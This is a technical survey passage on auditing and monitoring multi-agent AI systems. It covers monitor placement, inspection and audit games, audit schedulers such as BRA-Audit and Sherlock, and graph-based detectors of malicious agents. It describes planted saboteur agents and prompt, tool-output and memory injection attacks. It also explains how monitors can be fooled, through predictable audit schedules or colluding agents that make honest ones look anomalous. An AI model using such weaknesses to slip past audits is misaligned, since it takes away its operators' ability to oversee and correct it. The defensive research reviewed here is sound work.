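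When two nodes are attacked, monitors with the lists (2, 1) and (4, 2) measure the same mixture, the second twice as strongly, so they count as one monitor and the bound is infinite. If the operator replaces the second with a monitor whose list is (1, 2), the bound becomes finite. Neither of these monitors can achieve that alone, so this is another case where a pair is worth more than the sum of its members' separate values. Engineers who choose sensors by a log-determinant score also favour independent measurements.

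The highest-ranked nodes can fail the condition, because several of them may measure the same mixture. Nguyen and colleagues start with the top-ranked nodes and add the next one down until the set meets the condition for every attack they consider. In simulations on random networks of 20 and 30 nodes, the median result was about as good as the best set within the budget, but the method typically used one more monitor than the budget allowed, which gave it an advantage in the comparison.

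The condition depends on linear equations with known weights, which nobody has for agents that exchange text. The warning about duplicates still applies, and an operator with a list of incidents can check whether two monitors flag the same runs. If they do, the second adds nothing to coverage. Centrality is a reasonable guide when a system is new, but coverage is better once there are enough incidents to measure it.

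### One central monitor or several local ones

An operator can also give each worker its own monitor or have one monitor read everything. Tchuente (2025), in *Too Big to Monitor?*, models this choice for a regulator of n identical units, such as nursing homes. Units make more effort when the regulator monitors them more intensively. They also make more effort when their neighbours do, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strong this influence is. In the basic version, central monitoring takes the influence into account and local monitoring ignores it, but central monitoring costs more. If the regulator chooses the best intensity, total welfare is

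W = n/(1 − λ) + n²φ²/(2K(1 − λ)²)

where φ is the effectiveness of monitoring, K is its cost, and λ is zero under local monitoring.

Tchuente concludes that central monitoring is better once the influence between units is strong enough, and the formula supports this. Tchuente also concludes that larger networks need less influence for central monitoring to be better, but the formula implies the opposite. Suppose φ is 1, λ is 0.2 under central monitoring, and K is 1 for local monitoring and 2 for central. With two units, central monitoring is slightly better (4.06 against 4.00), but with ten it is clearly worse (51.6 against 60). The proof assumes that welfare under local monitoring grows only in proportion to n, but that welfare also contains an n² term. A fixed cost for setting up a central office could produce the threshold that Tchuente expects, because a larger network would spread that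 cost over more units.

The evidence from US nursing homes has similar problems. Tchuente counts the homes in the Special Focus Facility programme, a federal scheme for persistently poor performers. This count rises more steeply with the total number of homes once a county has more than about seven homes or a chain has more than about 34. (The estimated break for counties, 2.20 on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to nine homes.) But the regression compares the number of failing homes with the logarithm of the total number, so the line would bend upwards even if every home had the same risk of failing.

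Ratings within a county are also more closely related in large counties. In these counties, a one-star rise in the neighbours' average is associated with a 0.76-star rise in a home's own rating, compared with 0.15 stars in small counties. Much of this difference could arise because an average over many neighbours is less noisy. If the ratings of any two homes in the same county had a correlation of only 0.1, the associated rise would be 0.18 stars with two neighbours and 0.74 with 25.

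Some results fit the model better. In large counties, the number of deficiencies inspectors recorded varied more between homes and worsened more between inspections. However, large chains were more uniform than small ones, which the model does not predict. The same federal agency regulates all the homes, so the data cannot show whether central monitoring works better than local monitoring.

The useful part for AI agents is the reason for central monitoring, which is that some harm crosses from one unit to another, as in the kettle run. An operator can estimate how often this happens by counting the recorded incidents that no single worker's monitor would have caught. There is no reason to expect a threshold at seven or 34 agents.

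### Inspections that the inspected party expects

Choosing monitor positions by coverage assumes that incidents don't depend on where the monitors are. That assumption fails if the inspected party can anticipate inspections and adapt. Mathematicians model such situations as inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys these models. An important idea in this field is leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it.

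*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without permission. The hospital can inspect only some of the accesses, so it publishes the probability of inspecting each one and the punishment for a violation. The employee then does whatever is best for them given both.

Their formula for the employee's payoff leads to a simple rule. Let g be the gain from a violation that goes unnoticed, L the loss if an inspection catches it, and p the probability of inspection. The expected payoff of a violation is

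(1 − p) × g − p × L

If obeying the rules pays zero, a violation brings no benefit when

p ≥ g/(g + L)

Suppose an operator wants to deter three agents. Agents A and B would each gain 1 from an undetected violation, agent C would gain 4, and each would lose 4 if caught. The operator must inspect A and B with probability 1/5 = 0.2 each and C with probability 4/8 = 0.5, which adds up to 0.9 audits a round. One auditor can manage this by drawing lots each round, with a 10% chance of inspecting nobody. If the operator instead divides the 0.9 audits equally, each agent is inspected with probability 0.3, and C can still expect to gain 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6 from a violation.

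The calculation assumes that an audit always detects a violation. If it detects only 80% of violations, the operator has to divide each audit probability by 0.8. The total then rises to 1.125 audits a round, too many for one auditor.

The operator can publish these probabilities but has to keep each draw secret. A fixed schedule that inspects agent A every fifth round has the right average inspection rate, but the probability of inspection is zero in the other four rounds.

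A heavier penalty reduces the number of audits needed. If A would lose 99 instead of 4, a 1% chance of inspection would be enough. Blocki and colleagues include the harm from punishment in their model, because heavy fines can create a climate of fear that makes a hospital less productive. An operator who punishes an agent by withdrawing its tools also loses the work the agent would have done with them.

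When there are too few audits to deter everyone, the operator also has to consider how much damage each violation would do, because the rule includes only the agent's gain, which may be small even when the damage is large. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each inspect only certain targets, such as financial or privacy violations, and allows a different punishment for each target. At the refund desk, a privacy specialist with spare time might be unable to inspect suspicious refunds.

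An operator might also adjust the audit rates after seeing what the agents report. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this for people claiming benefits or credit. Claims that pay more need more audits. In one of their examples, an honest claim pays 1, a false one pays 2, and the penalty is 4, so an agency has to audit just over a quarter of the higher claims to make lying unprofitable. They prove that adjusting the rates to the reports gains nothing over a fixed, announced policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that there are so many claimants that no single one affects the overall pattern of reports, which isn't true of a desk with five agents.

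Commitment matters because an auditor who is free to choose may stop auditing when violations become rare. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models one language model that answers questions, the solver, and another that decides whether to check the answers, the auditor. Suppose the auditor gains 10 points for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for each audit, and receives no penalty for false alarms. Auditing is then worthwhile only if more than 10% of answers are bad, so at equilibrium 10% of answers are bad. A heavier penalty for the solver lowers the equilibrium rate of auditing but leaves the 10% unchanged. An operator who has committed to an audit rate avoids this, because the audits continue even when they find nothing.

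### Whether AI agents respond to penalties

The deterrence rule assumes that agents respond to the prospect of a penalty. Agarwal and colleagues treat an incentive as a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, without claiming that language models think about rewards. They trained a seven-billion-parameter coding model as the solver, alongside an auditor that wrote tests to expose its errors. When the rewards for both models changed during training, the share of wrong programs among all the solver's responses fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards, it stayed near 60%. They did only one training run for each method. On a separate set of problems, the solver trained with changing rewards again made fewer errors, but it also declined to answer more often and solved fewer problems than one trained with a simple fixed reward.

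This kind of learning stops when the operator deploys a model and its weights no longer change. The agent might still react to a warning in its instructions, but *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) found no sign of this in an experiment with two commercial models and 60 office tasks. Agents told that their bonus and continued employment depended on success succeeded on 86.7% of tasks, compared with 90% for agents given neutral instructions under otherwise equal conditions, a difference well within chance (p = 0.62). The experiment was a weak test of deterrence, because agents hardly ever claimed success falsely under either set of instructions. Still, an operator has no good reason to assume that a deployed agent will behave better because it might be audited.

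The deterrence rule may still work as intended for the people around an agent. A customer who invents refund claims can weigh the risk of an audit, and so can a supplier whose contract depends on how its agent behaves.

Random audits are also useful when nobody responds to them. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) writes that if deterrence fails, the inspector's second aim is to detect the violation as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability. A fixed audit pattern can miss even an accidental fault. If a log stores the refund desk's runs one after another, with 40 messages in each, an auditor who reads every fortieth message always lands on the same position in each run. If that position holds the closing reply to the customer, the auditor never reads the manager's instruction. Random selection gives every message a chance of being read, which the operator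 also needs to estimate how much harm there is.

However, random audits can take longer to find a fault. If a fault is present in every round, auditing every fifth round finds it in three rounds on average and five at most. Auditing each round with probability 0.2 takes five rounds on average and has a 5% chance of taking more than 13. An operator mainly worried about accidental faults can divide the rounds into blocks of five and audit one random round in each block. This avoids a fixed pattern and finds a persistent fault within nine rounds.

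Auditing often enough to deter violations also produces false alarms. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on inspection games, notes that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases and that both sides want to avoid false alarms. If the 0.9 audits per round in the example deter all three agents, every audit examines an innocent agent. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the operator would wrongly accuse an agent about once every 22 rounds.

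### An audit scheduler for personal agents

Su also proposes PAIR, a layer of software that allocates money, permissions and audits to a long-lived personal agent. Its audit scheduler combines a choice of checks with random inspection. Each available check k has a cost and a probability sₖ of detecting a false claim. The scheduler looks for the affordable set of checks with the highest combined detection probability,

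1 − Π(1 − sₖ)

where the product runs over the checks in the set. It then decides at random which claims to inspect, because in Su's view a dishonest agent that can predict the audits is effectively unaudited.

To save computation, the scheduler ranks checks by how much they reduce log(1 − sₖ) per unit of budget. This is the benefit-per-cost rule, and it can fail here as it did before. Suppose the budget is 4 and three checks are available: a log check that uses 1 and detects 50% of false claims, a software test that uses 2 and detects 70%, and a human review that uses 4 and detects 90%. The scheduler picks the log check and the test, which together detect 85%. That leaves too little budget for the human review, which would detect 90% on its own. Three checks have only eight combinations, so the scheduler could try them all.

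The formula also assumes that the checks fail independently, so the combined figure of 85% is too high if the log check and the test rely on the same incorrect order record. An operator can find out whether the checks fail independently by running both on planted faults and counting how many each one misses and how many they both miss.

Su tested the full system only in simulation. Turning verification off raised the share of success claims that were false from 11.5% to 13.7%. It also increased the value of completed tasks per unit of computing cost by 14%, because verification uses resources. When bonuses were counted as a cost, however, turning verification off reduced net value by 8.7%. The simulator's equations make the agents respond to verification. The experiment with real models used neither the scheduler nor random audits.

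## Planted-fault experiments on when to audit during a run

After placing the monitors, an operator still has to decide when during a run to audit more closely. An audit at the end may come too late to prevent harm, but checking every step uses many more calls. Researchers compare audit schedules by planting faults in runs and measuring how badly the faults damage the result under each schedule.

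### Checking every step or only the end

The trade-off is easiest to calculate when agents work in a chain and a failed check sends them back to the last good point. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, consider a chain of n steps, each of which goes wrong with probability ε. The system checks its work after every k steps. A check costs c times as much as a step, and if it finds an error, the system repeats all k steps. The expected cost, counted in steps, is

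T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

A chain of n steps that is checked every k steps has n/k segments. Each attempt at a segment takes k + c steps of work, where c is the work of one check, and a segment needs (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average before it is free of errors, where ε is the error rate per step. The expected total work is the product of these three quantities. On arithmetic chains of 16 steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made an error in about 4.9% of steps. If a check takes as much work as one step, the expected total is 33.6 steps of work when checking every step, 24.4 when checking every four steps and 37.9 when checking only at the end. The measured total when checking every four steps was 24.2.

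When errors are rare and checks take little compute, the best interval is roughly √(c/ε), so checks that take more compute call for longer intervals. This assumes that a check takes the same compute however many steps it covers, as it did for the short program used in this test. If the compute grows in proportion to k, the best interval is a single step. A model that reads transcripts falls in between, because longer segments contain more text but every call also includes the task description.

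Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, used planted faults to compare checking only at the end of a run with checking at every handoff. In their chain, which answers questions about company accounts, a researcher extracts figures, an analyst computes changes, a writer turns them into prose and a reviewer edits the result. Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers just after the researcher's step. Without checks, 60.7% of the errors survived into the final report. A rule-based check against reference figures left 58.4% when run only at the end and 16.2% when run at every handoff.

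The end check could only report errors, because no agent came after it to correct them and the experiment didn't send reports back. Most of the gap therefore measures the value of being able to make corrections, so it is weaker evidence against auditing only at the end than it appears. A separate test is better evidence about timing. GPT-4o, without the reference figures, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report, partly because later agents had left out some of the wrong numbers.

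Singh and Pawar's advice to check early holds, since the first check alone caught 75.4% of all planted errors and the three together caught 76.9%. They also conclude that the check before the last agent is hardly worth running, because it caught only 10.7% of the planted errors. That figure is low partly because only 24.6% of the errors were still in the text by then. The check caught about 43% of those, while the first and second checks caught about 78% and 74% of the errors present when they ran.

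Checks on incoming material also leave a gap, which Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, describe in a purely mathematical model. Each step makes a new error with probability g, and a check catches an inherited error with probability ρ. In a long chain, the share of corrupted outputs settles at

g / (g + ρ − gρ)

With g at 10% and no checks, 41% of outputs are corrupted after five steps and 93% after 25. Checks that catch 60% of inherited errors hold the share below 16%. Perfect checks still leave 10% of outputs corrupted, because nothing has checked the newest output.

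Even when errors arise naturally, checking every step may be no better than checking a few. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, tested single coding agents on 500 software tasks. These are the results for one of their two models:

| Checking strategy | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Make three complete attempts and choose one | 75.9% | 3.50 |
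| Compare three actions at every step, judged by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Compare three actions at every step, judged by a small model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Compare three actions at 3.4% of steps, judged by a trained small model | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The gain in the last row is about nine tasks, and repeated runs differed by about a percentage point. The small model also scores every proposed action to decide which ones need alternatives, and the cost figures exclude that work. Some check therefore still runs at every step, and the saving comes from generating fewer alternatives. In a preliminary study, checking only the final steps did as well as checking every step, but checking at fixed intervals did not, so the choice of steps seems to matter as well as their number.

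### How BRA-Audit chooses audit points

BRA-Audit, the scheduler that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, uses the shape of the execution graph to choose which steps to audit. A language model does the auditing, without human review. After each round of messages, the system updates the graph and selects audit points, which are the outputs to audit in the next round.

The scheduler first gives each output u a weight:

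w(u) = audit gap × downstream reach

The audit gap is the number of rounds from the auditor's last check of the agent that produced u to the coming round, so an agent checked in the latest round has a gap of 1. The downstream reach is the number of outputs that depend on u, directly or through others, plus one for u itself. An output therefore weighs more if the auditor hasn't checked its agent for a long time or if many later outputs depend on it.

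The next step is to find the unchecked context of every output v, which consists of v and all earlier outputs with a path to v that passes through no audit point. The exposure of v is the sum of the weights in its unchecked context, and the total exposure J is the sum of the exposures of all outputs. A heavy output therefore adds its weight to J again for every later output it reaches unchecked.

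The scheduler then picks audit points greedily, by how much each one lowers J, until the budget runs out. The budget is the audit ratio times the number of candidate outputs, rounded down.

As an example, we can treat the kettle run as a chain of five outputs with audit gaps of 1. J starts at 55, the sum of the exposures.

| Output | Weight | Exposure | Cut in J if audited alone |
|---|---|---|---|
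| Customer's request | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Order worker's reply | 4 | 9 | 27 |
| Manager's instruction | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| Refund | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Final confirmation | 1 | 15 | 0 |

With one audit, the scheduler picks the order worker's reply. The auditor reads an audit point together with everything that led to it since the previous audit points, so here it sees a request about a coat and a reply about a kettle before any money has moved. Auditing the last output cuts off no later steps, so a separate rule requires the scheduler, in the final round, to audit the agent that produces the final result. This audit counts towards the budget.

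If the auditor approves a region, it trusts that region's last output in later audits that round and doesn't read further back. If it finds a problem, the system blocks the information from spreading, discards the affected work, then reruns and re-audits the region. Placing audit points closer together reduces the work that has to be repeated. But the plan for each round relies on the previous round's graph, so it works best when agents keep communicating in the same pattern.

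### Audits that are worth more together

In a graph with branches, one audit can increase the value of another. Suppose output u feeds a and b, which both feed v, and all audit gaps are 1. The weights are 4 for u, 2 for a, 2 for b and 1 for v.

| Audit points | Exposure of u | Exposure of a | Exposure of b | Exposure of v | J | Cut in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 25 | – |
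| a | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 23 | 2 |
| a and b | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 8 |
| u | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 12 |
| u and a | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 14 |

Auditing either a or b alone cuts J by only 2, because an error in u can still reach v through the other. Auditing both blocks both routes and cuts J by 8, so the second audit contributes 6. Because a second audit can reduce J by more than the first, the standard 63% guarantee for greedy choices, which requires diminishing returns, does not apply to J.

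The greedy choice still finds the best pair on this graph, taking u first and then a or b. If u isn't a candidate, however, it can miss the pair a and b, just as it missed the useful pair of monitors in the earlier example. We can only find out by experiment whether this happens often enough to matter.

### Results under attack

Wang and colleagues tested BRA-Audit in three settings. In the first, AgentsNet, agents exchanged messages with their neighbours in a network to solve coordination problems, such as electing a leader or choosing colours that differ from their neighbours'. In the second, several agents worked on each of 150 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. In the third, agents developed research ideas together. The experimenters instructed 20% of the agents to make the task fail by supplying false claims, misleading evidence or corrupted results.

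The table gives the AgentsNet results, with tokens for the whole run in thousands.

| System | How it checks | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | No checks | 0.816 | 26.7 |
| Attack | No checks | 0.441 | 39.5 |
| GuardAgent | Turns safety rules into executable checks | 0.574 | 42.8 |
| AuditAgent | Audits round by round | 0.714 | 48.4 |
| TrinityGuard | Uses monitors assigned in advance | 0.763 | 55.0 |
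| BRA-Audit | Audits the points it selects | 0.821 | 54.5 |
| PeerGuard | Has agents inspect each other during their exchanges | 0.836 | 65.8 |
| Multi-Agent Debate | Has agents argue over their answers | 0.866 | 76.1 |

BRA-Audit brought the score back to the level of a run without an attack. It used 17% fewer tokens in total than PeerGuard and 28% fewer than debate, although both of those scored higher. BRA-Audit added 15,000 tokens to the attacked run, while PeerGuard added 26,300 and debate added 36,600.

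Debate and PeerGuard scored above the run without an attack, so they must also have corrected ordinary mistakes. BRA-Audit may have done the same, so a score near 0.816 doesn't prove that it neutralised every malicious agent. A fairer comparison would also report each defence's score on runs without an attack.

TrinityGuard is a useful comparison because it used about as many tokens as BRA-Audit but fixed its monitors in advance, whereas BRA-Audit chose its audit points each round. BRA-Audit scored higher on AgentsNet and on the research task (0.902 against 0.808), and the two tied at 86.0% on BIG-Bench Hard.

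Wang and colleagues also removed each part of the weight separately. The overall score fell from 0.821 to 0.758 without the audit gap, and to 0.793 without downstream reach. Tracking which agents had gone unchecked thus contributed more than counting dependent outputs. This suggests a simpler baseline that the comparison lacks, a rota that audits every agent in turn.

### Larger and smaller budgets

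The next table shows the effect of the audit ratio. Tokens are again in thousands, and the false-alarm rate is the share of attack-free runs in which the auditor reported a problem.

| Task and audit ratio | Score | Audit tokens | Rollback tokens | Total tokens | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, 0.2 | 0.760 | 0.74 | 2.84 | 6.90 | 0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 0.4, random placement | 0.820 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 8.01 | – |
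| BIG-Bench Hard, 0.4 | 0.860 | 2.09 | 1.81 | 8.18 | 4.67% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 0.6 | 0.873 | 3.91 | 1.35 | 9.57 | – |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 1.0 | 0.893 | 5.57 | 0.94 | 11.31 | 12% |
| Research, 0.2 | 0.757 | 2.24 | 13.14 | 33.2 | 0% |
| Research, 0.4, random placement | 0.821 | 5.43 | 9.13 | 37.4 | – |
| Research, 0.4 | 0.902 | 5.82 | 9.38 | 38.5 | 6% |
| Research, 0.6 | 0.906 | 9.11 | 7.17 | 42.9 | – |
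| Research, 1.0 | 0.897 | 11.13 | 5.64 | 46.8 | 16% |

More audits reduced the work that had to be repeated, but they always used more tokens than they saved. On BIG-Bench Hard, raising the audit ratio from 0.2 to 1.0 saved 1,900 rollback tokens and added 4,830 audit tokens. It also produced more correct answers, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, where the gain was 15 out of 150. Raising the ratio to 0.6 gained two more, and auditing everything gained another three. On the research task, the score hardly changed above a ratio of 0.4.

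The comparison with random placement is the most direct test of whether the exposure formula works. On BIG-Bench Hard, placing audits by the formula led to 129 correct answers out of 150, and placing them at random led to 123, a difference of 0.040. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration three times and report standard deviations below 2%, so the gap is probably more than variation between repeats. But 150 questions are a small sample. If six questions were answered correctly only with the formula and none only with random placement, a split at least that lopsided would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If the split were seven to one, the figure would be 7%.

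The research result is stronger. The score there is the average of marks out of five for innovation, safety and feasibility, divided by five, so the difference of 0.081 is about 0.4 of a mark. Even so, randomly placed audits recovered most of the lost score in both settings. On BIG-Bench Hard, they raised the score from 0.393 under attack to 0.820, and better placement added another 0.040. One likely reason is that an auditor reads everything back to the previous audit point, so it can catch a malicious agent that wasn't selected for auditing.

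The false-alarm rates need the most caution, because the attacked runs all contained malicious agents and most real runs don't. At the refund desk, with 990 harmless runs a day, a rate of 4.67% would make the system discard and repeat correct work in about 46 runs. Auditing everything would raise that number to about 119, while at most ten runs a day would have a real problem to repair. An audit ratio that looks good under constant attack could therefore be a poor choice for this desk.

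### Sherlock and the evidence on which steps matter

BRA-Audit assumes that an output matters more if more of the later work depends on it. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested which steps matter by planting faults in workflows for reasoning, mathematics and programming. The experiment damaged one step at a time, reran everything after it and measured the loss in final accuracy. Just over half of the faults replaced a step's output. The rest altered its instructions or removed some of its context, in proportions based on an earlier study of real multi-agent failures. The experiment covered more than 100 graphs and 15,000 traces.

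Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least, because later steps often corrected them. Middle steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable, while the number of steps that directly used a step's output made little difference. Sherlock therefore checks the last step first, then the first step, then the middle steps, starting with those that have the most inputs.

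In practice, the rule about the final result brings this ranking closer to BRA-Audit's, although BRA-Audit's formula appears to do the opposite by giving the last output the smallest weight. On the diamond graph, with two audits in the final round, both methods would check u and v. They differ more in the middle of a long workflow, where BRA-Audit counts every dependent output as exposed and does not account for agents that repair what they receive.

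Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, offer a way to measure that repair. They run each task with and without a planted error, and a model scores how much each agent's input and output changed. From these scores they estimate how strongly each agent passes errors on. To predict the effect on the final answer, they multiply the estimates along each path and add up the results. In a simplified version, if agent a passes on half of an error and agent v passes on a fifth of what it receives, a tenth of the error gets through by that route.

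Across three models, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread of errors, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. An operator could use such estimates in place of BRA-Audit's count of dependent outputs, but would need a set of paired runs for every workflow, and presumably new ones whenever an agent changes.

Sherlock also chooses a verifier for each step. All the verifiers use language models. Some have the same model or a stronger one criticise an answer, while others compare several answers or stage a debate. A single check can make a step take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much, so a small trained model picks the verifier with the highest expected accuracy gain after a deduction for cost.

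To hide the delay, Sherlock lets the following steps start while the verifier is still working. If the verifier leaves the output unchanged, the system keeps the work done in the meantime. If it makes a real change, the system goes back, discards everything that relied on the old output and runs it again. The expected waste is

(1 − m) × cost of the work done ahead

where m is the probability that the verifier agrees with the original. With m at 0.8 and three steps' worth of work done ahead, the average waste is 0.6 of a step.

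Sherlock also needs a quick way to tell a real change from a rewording. For written instructions and tool use, it measures how much the wording of the two versions overlaps. This measure was no better than guessing for code and mathematics, so Sherlock always reruns the dependent steps in those tasks.

Sherlock improved accuracy by an average of 18.3% across three benchmarks compared with no verification. Its placement of checks also beat random and even spacing at the same budget. Running ahead of pending checks cut the average time to finish the work by 51% to 63%, and the time until the last check was complete by 22% to 49%. Two of the three benchmarks had also supplied planted faults for the ranking, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the ranking transfers to new kinds of work. The main agent was a model with eight billion parameters, and stronger agents may repair more of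 the errors from earlier steps.

### Recovered answers and harm already done

All these experiments score the final result. This is reasonable for a reasoning question, since a wrong intermediate answer harms nobody once the system has corrected it, but it is not enough for an agent that acts on the world. The earlier experiment on repairing faulty runs showed that a run can end in the correct state even though the agent did something unsafe on the way. BRA-Audit's scores can't reveal such cases, so they are evidence that auditing restores task performance but little evidence about whether it prevents harm.

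Running ahead of the verifier makes this problem worse. At the refund desk, the payment worker could refund the kettle while a verifier was still reading the manager's instruction. Rolling back afterwards would correct the record but not recover the money. *Atomix* (2026), which studies how agents can undo tool calls, warns that restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work may repeat calls to outside services. The desk could then refund the customer twice.

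The payment call should therefore wait for its verdict, even if other steps run ahead. Checking the whole plan before the run would avoid the delay, but that requires a complete plan, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Agents that choose each step after seeing the last result don't have one.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) edited recorded runs so that an agent appeared to use an outdated version of a file or to act without information it needed. A trivial check could recognise one set of these faults perfectly, because the edit broke a regular pattern in the graph. They could not determine whether the same was true of a second set, made by a different method. They kept both sets for studying how detectors work but did not count them as evidence of how well detectors perform.

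BRA-Audit's malicious agents were told to make the task fail, and deliberate sabotage may leave clearer traces than an honest mistake, such as an order worker looking up the wrong purchase. Ro and colleagues reduced this risk by matching the frequency of each fault type to recorded failures, but that doesn't make the individual faults realistic. An auditor that does well on either set of planted faults still needs to be tested on mistakes that agents made on their own.

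## Planted-fault experiments on graph-based detection of suspect agents

BRA-Audit and Sherlock choose which outputs a language model should check. A graph-based detector is a much smaller program than a language model, so it can score every agent in every round. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its detector added about two seconds to a 32-second run. The detector gives each agent an anomaly score, which measures how far the agent's messages depart from a norm, and the system then cuts off the agents with the highest scores.

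Experimenters test these detectors by planting malicious agents, usually three in a group of eight. The agents exchange messages for three rounds in a chain, a tree, a random graph or a star, where one central agent connects to all the others. In a prompt attack, the experimenters instruct the malicious agents to argue for wrong answers. In a tool attack, a malicious agent passes on a harmful instruction found in a tool's output. In a memory attack, it works from false information planted in its context.

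### From messages to vectors

A ready-made language model called a sentence encoder turns each message into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Messages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

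A graph neural network then mixes each agent's vector with those of its neighbours in the communication graph. Suppose the central agent of a star has the vector (1, 0) and every other agent has (0, 1). A simple layer might give half the weight to an agent's own vector and half to the average of its neighbours' vectors. The central agent's new vector is then (0.5, 0.5). Real networks learn these weights from data. A second layer would bring in information from agents two steps away.

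Mixing can also hide the agent the detector is meant to find. Each outer agent's only neighbour is the central one, so its new vector is also (0.5, 0.5), and the agents are indistinguishable after one layer. Some detectors therefore keep each agent's own vector alongside the mixture. Adding the original vectors back restores the difference, giving (1.5, 0.5) for the central agent and (0.5, 1.5) for the rest.

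### Training on labelled attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained a graph neural network on recorded conversations in which they had labelled the malicious agents. The network takes as input a vector for each agent, computed from everything the agent has written so far, and a vector for each channel, computed from the messages sent along it. It then estimates the probability that each agent is malicious. After every round, G-Safeguard removes the suspects' outgoing channels, so they can receive messages but not send them.

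The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Attack success is the share of agents that give wrong or malicious answers after three rounds. The table lists it first without a defence and then with G-Safeguard.

| Communication graph | Prompt attack, commonsense questions | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 46% → 28% | 37% → 3% | 18% → 10% |
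| Tree | 45% → 32% | 48% → 4% | 19% → 9% |
| Star | 49% → 29% | 40% → 4% | 14% → 11% |
| Random | 54% → 29% | 26% → 3% | 15% → 11% |

The prompt attack results look worse than they are because about 29% of answers were already wrong before the agents had exchanged any messages. G-Safeguard therefore stopped nearly all of the spread. The benefit was larger for agents that were easier to persuade. With DeepSeek-V3 in a random graph, attack success fell from 76% to 32%.

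By contrast, tool attacks on agents running Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four graphs. For example, the success rate was 29% with G-Safeguard and 21% without it in the chain, and 25% and 17% in the star.

Wang and colleagues also trained the detector on groups of eight agents and applied it to larger groups without retraining. It reduced attack success from 23% to 2% with 80 agents and from 51% to 12% with 65 agents.

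### Training on normal runs and noise

BlindGuard learns from normal runs alone, because an operator who has never recorded an attack has no malicious agents to label. It describes each agent with three vectors: the agent's own message vector, a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors, and the average over all agents in the system. A small neural network compresses the three into one vector, z.

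To have something abnormal to train on, Miao and colleagues corrupt the message vectors of randomly chosen agents:

corrupted vector = x + α × ‖x‖ × random direction

Here x is the original vector, ‖x‖ is its length and α sets the amount of noise. They use α = 0.8, which moves the vector by 80% of its own length. Training then pulls the normal agents' z vectors together and pushes the corrupted ones away.

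For a new run with N agents, the anomaly score of agent i is

s(i) = −(1/N) × Σ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where sim is cosine similarity and the sum runs over all agents j, including i itself. The score is therefore the negative of the agent's average similarity to the group, and a higher score means a more unusual agent.

Researchers usually judge such scores by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious agent scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. In a test on random graphs, BlindGuard's AUC for prompt attacks fell from 75% at α = 0.8 to 52% at α = 0.03, where the corrupted vectors were almost identical to the normal ones.

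Much of BlindGuard's success comes from comparing the messages, which doesn't require training. When Miao and colleagues applied the same formula to the sentence encoder's raw vectors, without training, the AUC for prompt attacks on commonsense questions averaged 70% over the four graphs, compared with 79% for the trained detector. For memory attacks on the same kind of question, training raised the AUC only from 73% to 75%.

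BlindGuard isolates the three agents with the highest scores, and every test had exactly three malicious agents. An operator wouldn't know that number in advance. In prompt attacks on exam questions, average attack success was 37.6% without a defence, 21.8% when BlindGuard isolated three agents, and 27.7% when it isolated only two. Isolating agents based on a fixed score threshold doesn't require knowing the number. Compared with isolating the top three, this changed attack success by about one percentage point or less in five of eight comparisons and raised it by five or six points in the other three.

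### When honest agents score higher

A score based on similarity to the group works only if the honest agents resemble the group more than the malicious ones do. Suppose three of five agents are malicious and agree with each other perfectly, two are honest and also agree perfectly, and the similarity between the two camps is zero. The scores are

honest agent: −(1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = −0.4

malicious agent: −(1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = −0.6

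The honest agents look more anomalous because their score of −0.4 is higher than the malicious agents' −0.6. Isolating the three highest scorers would remove both honest agents and one malicious agent, leaving the other two malicious agents in charge. Excluding each agent's similarity to itself from the average changes the scores to −0.25 for honest agents and −0.5 for malicious ones, so the order stays the same.

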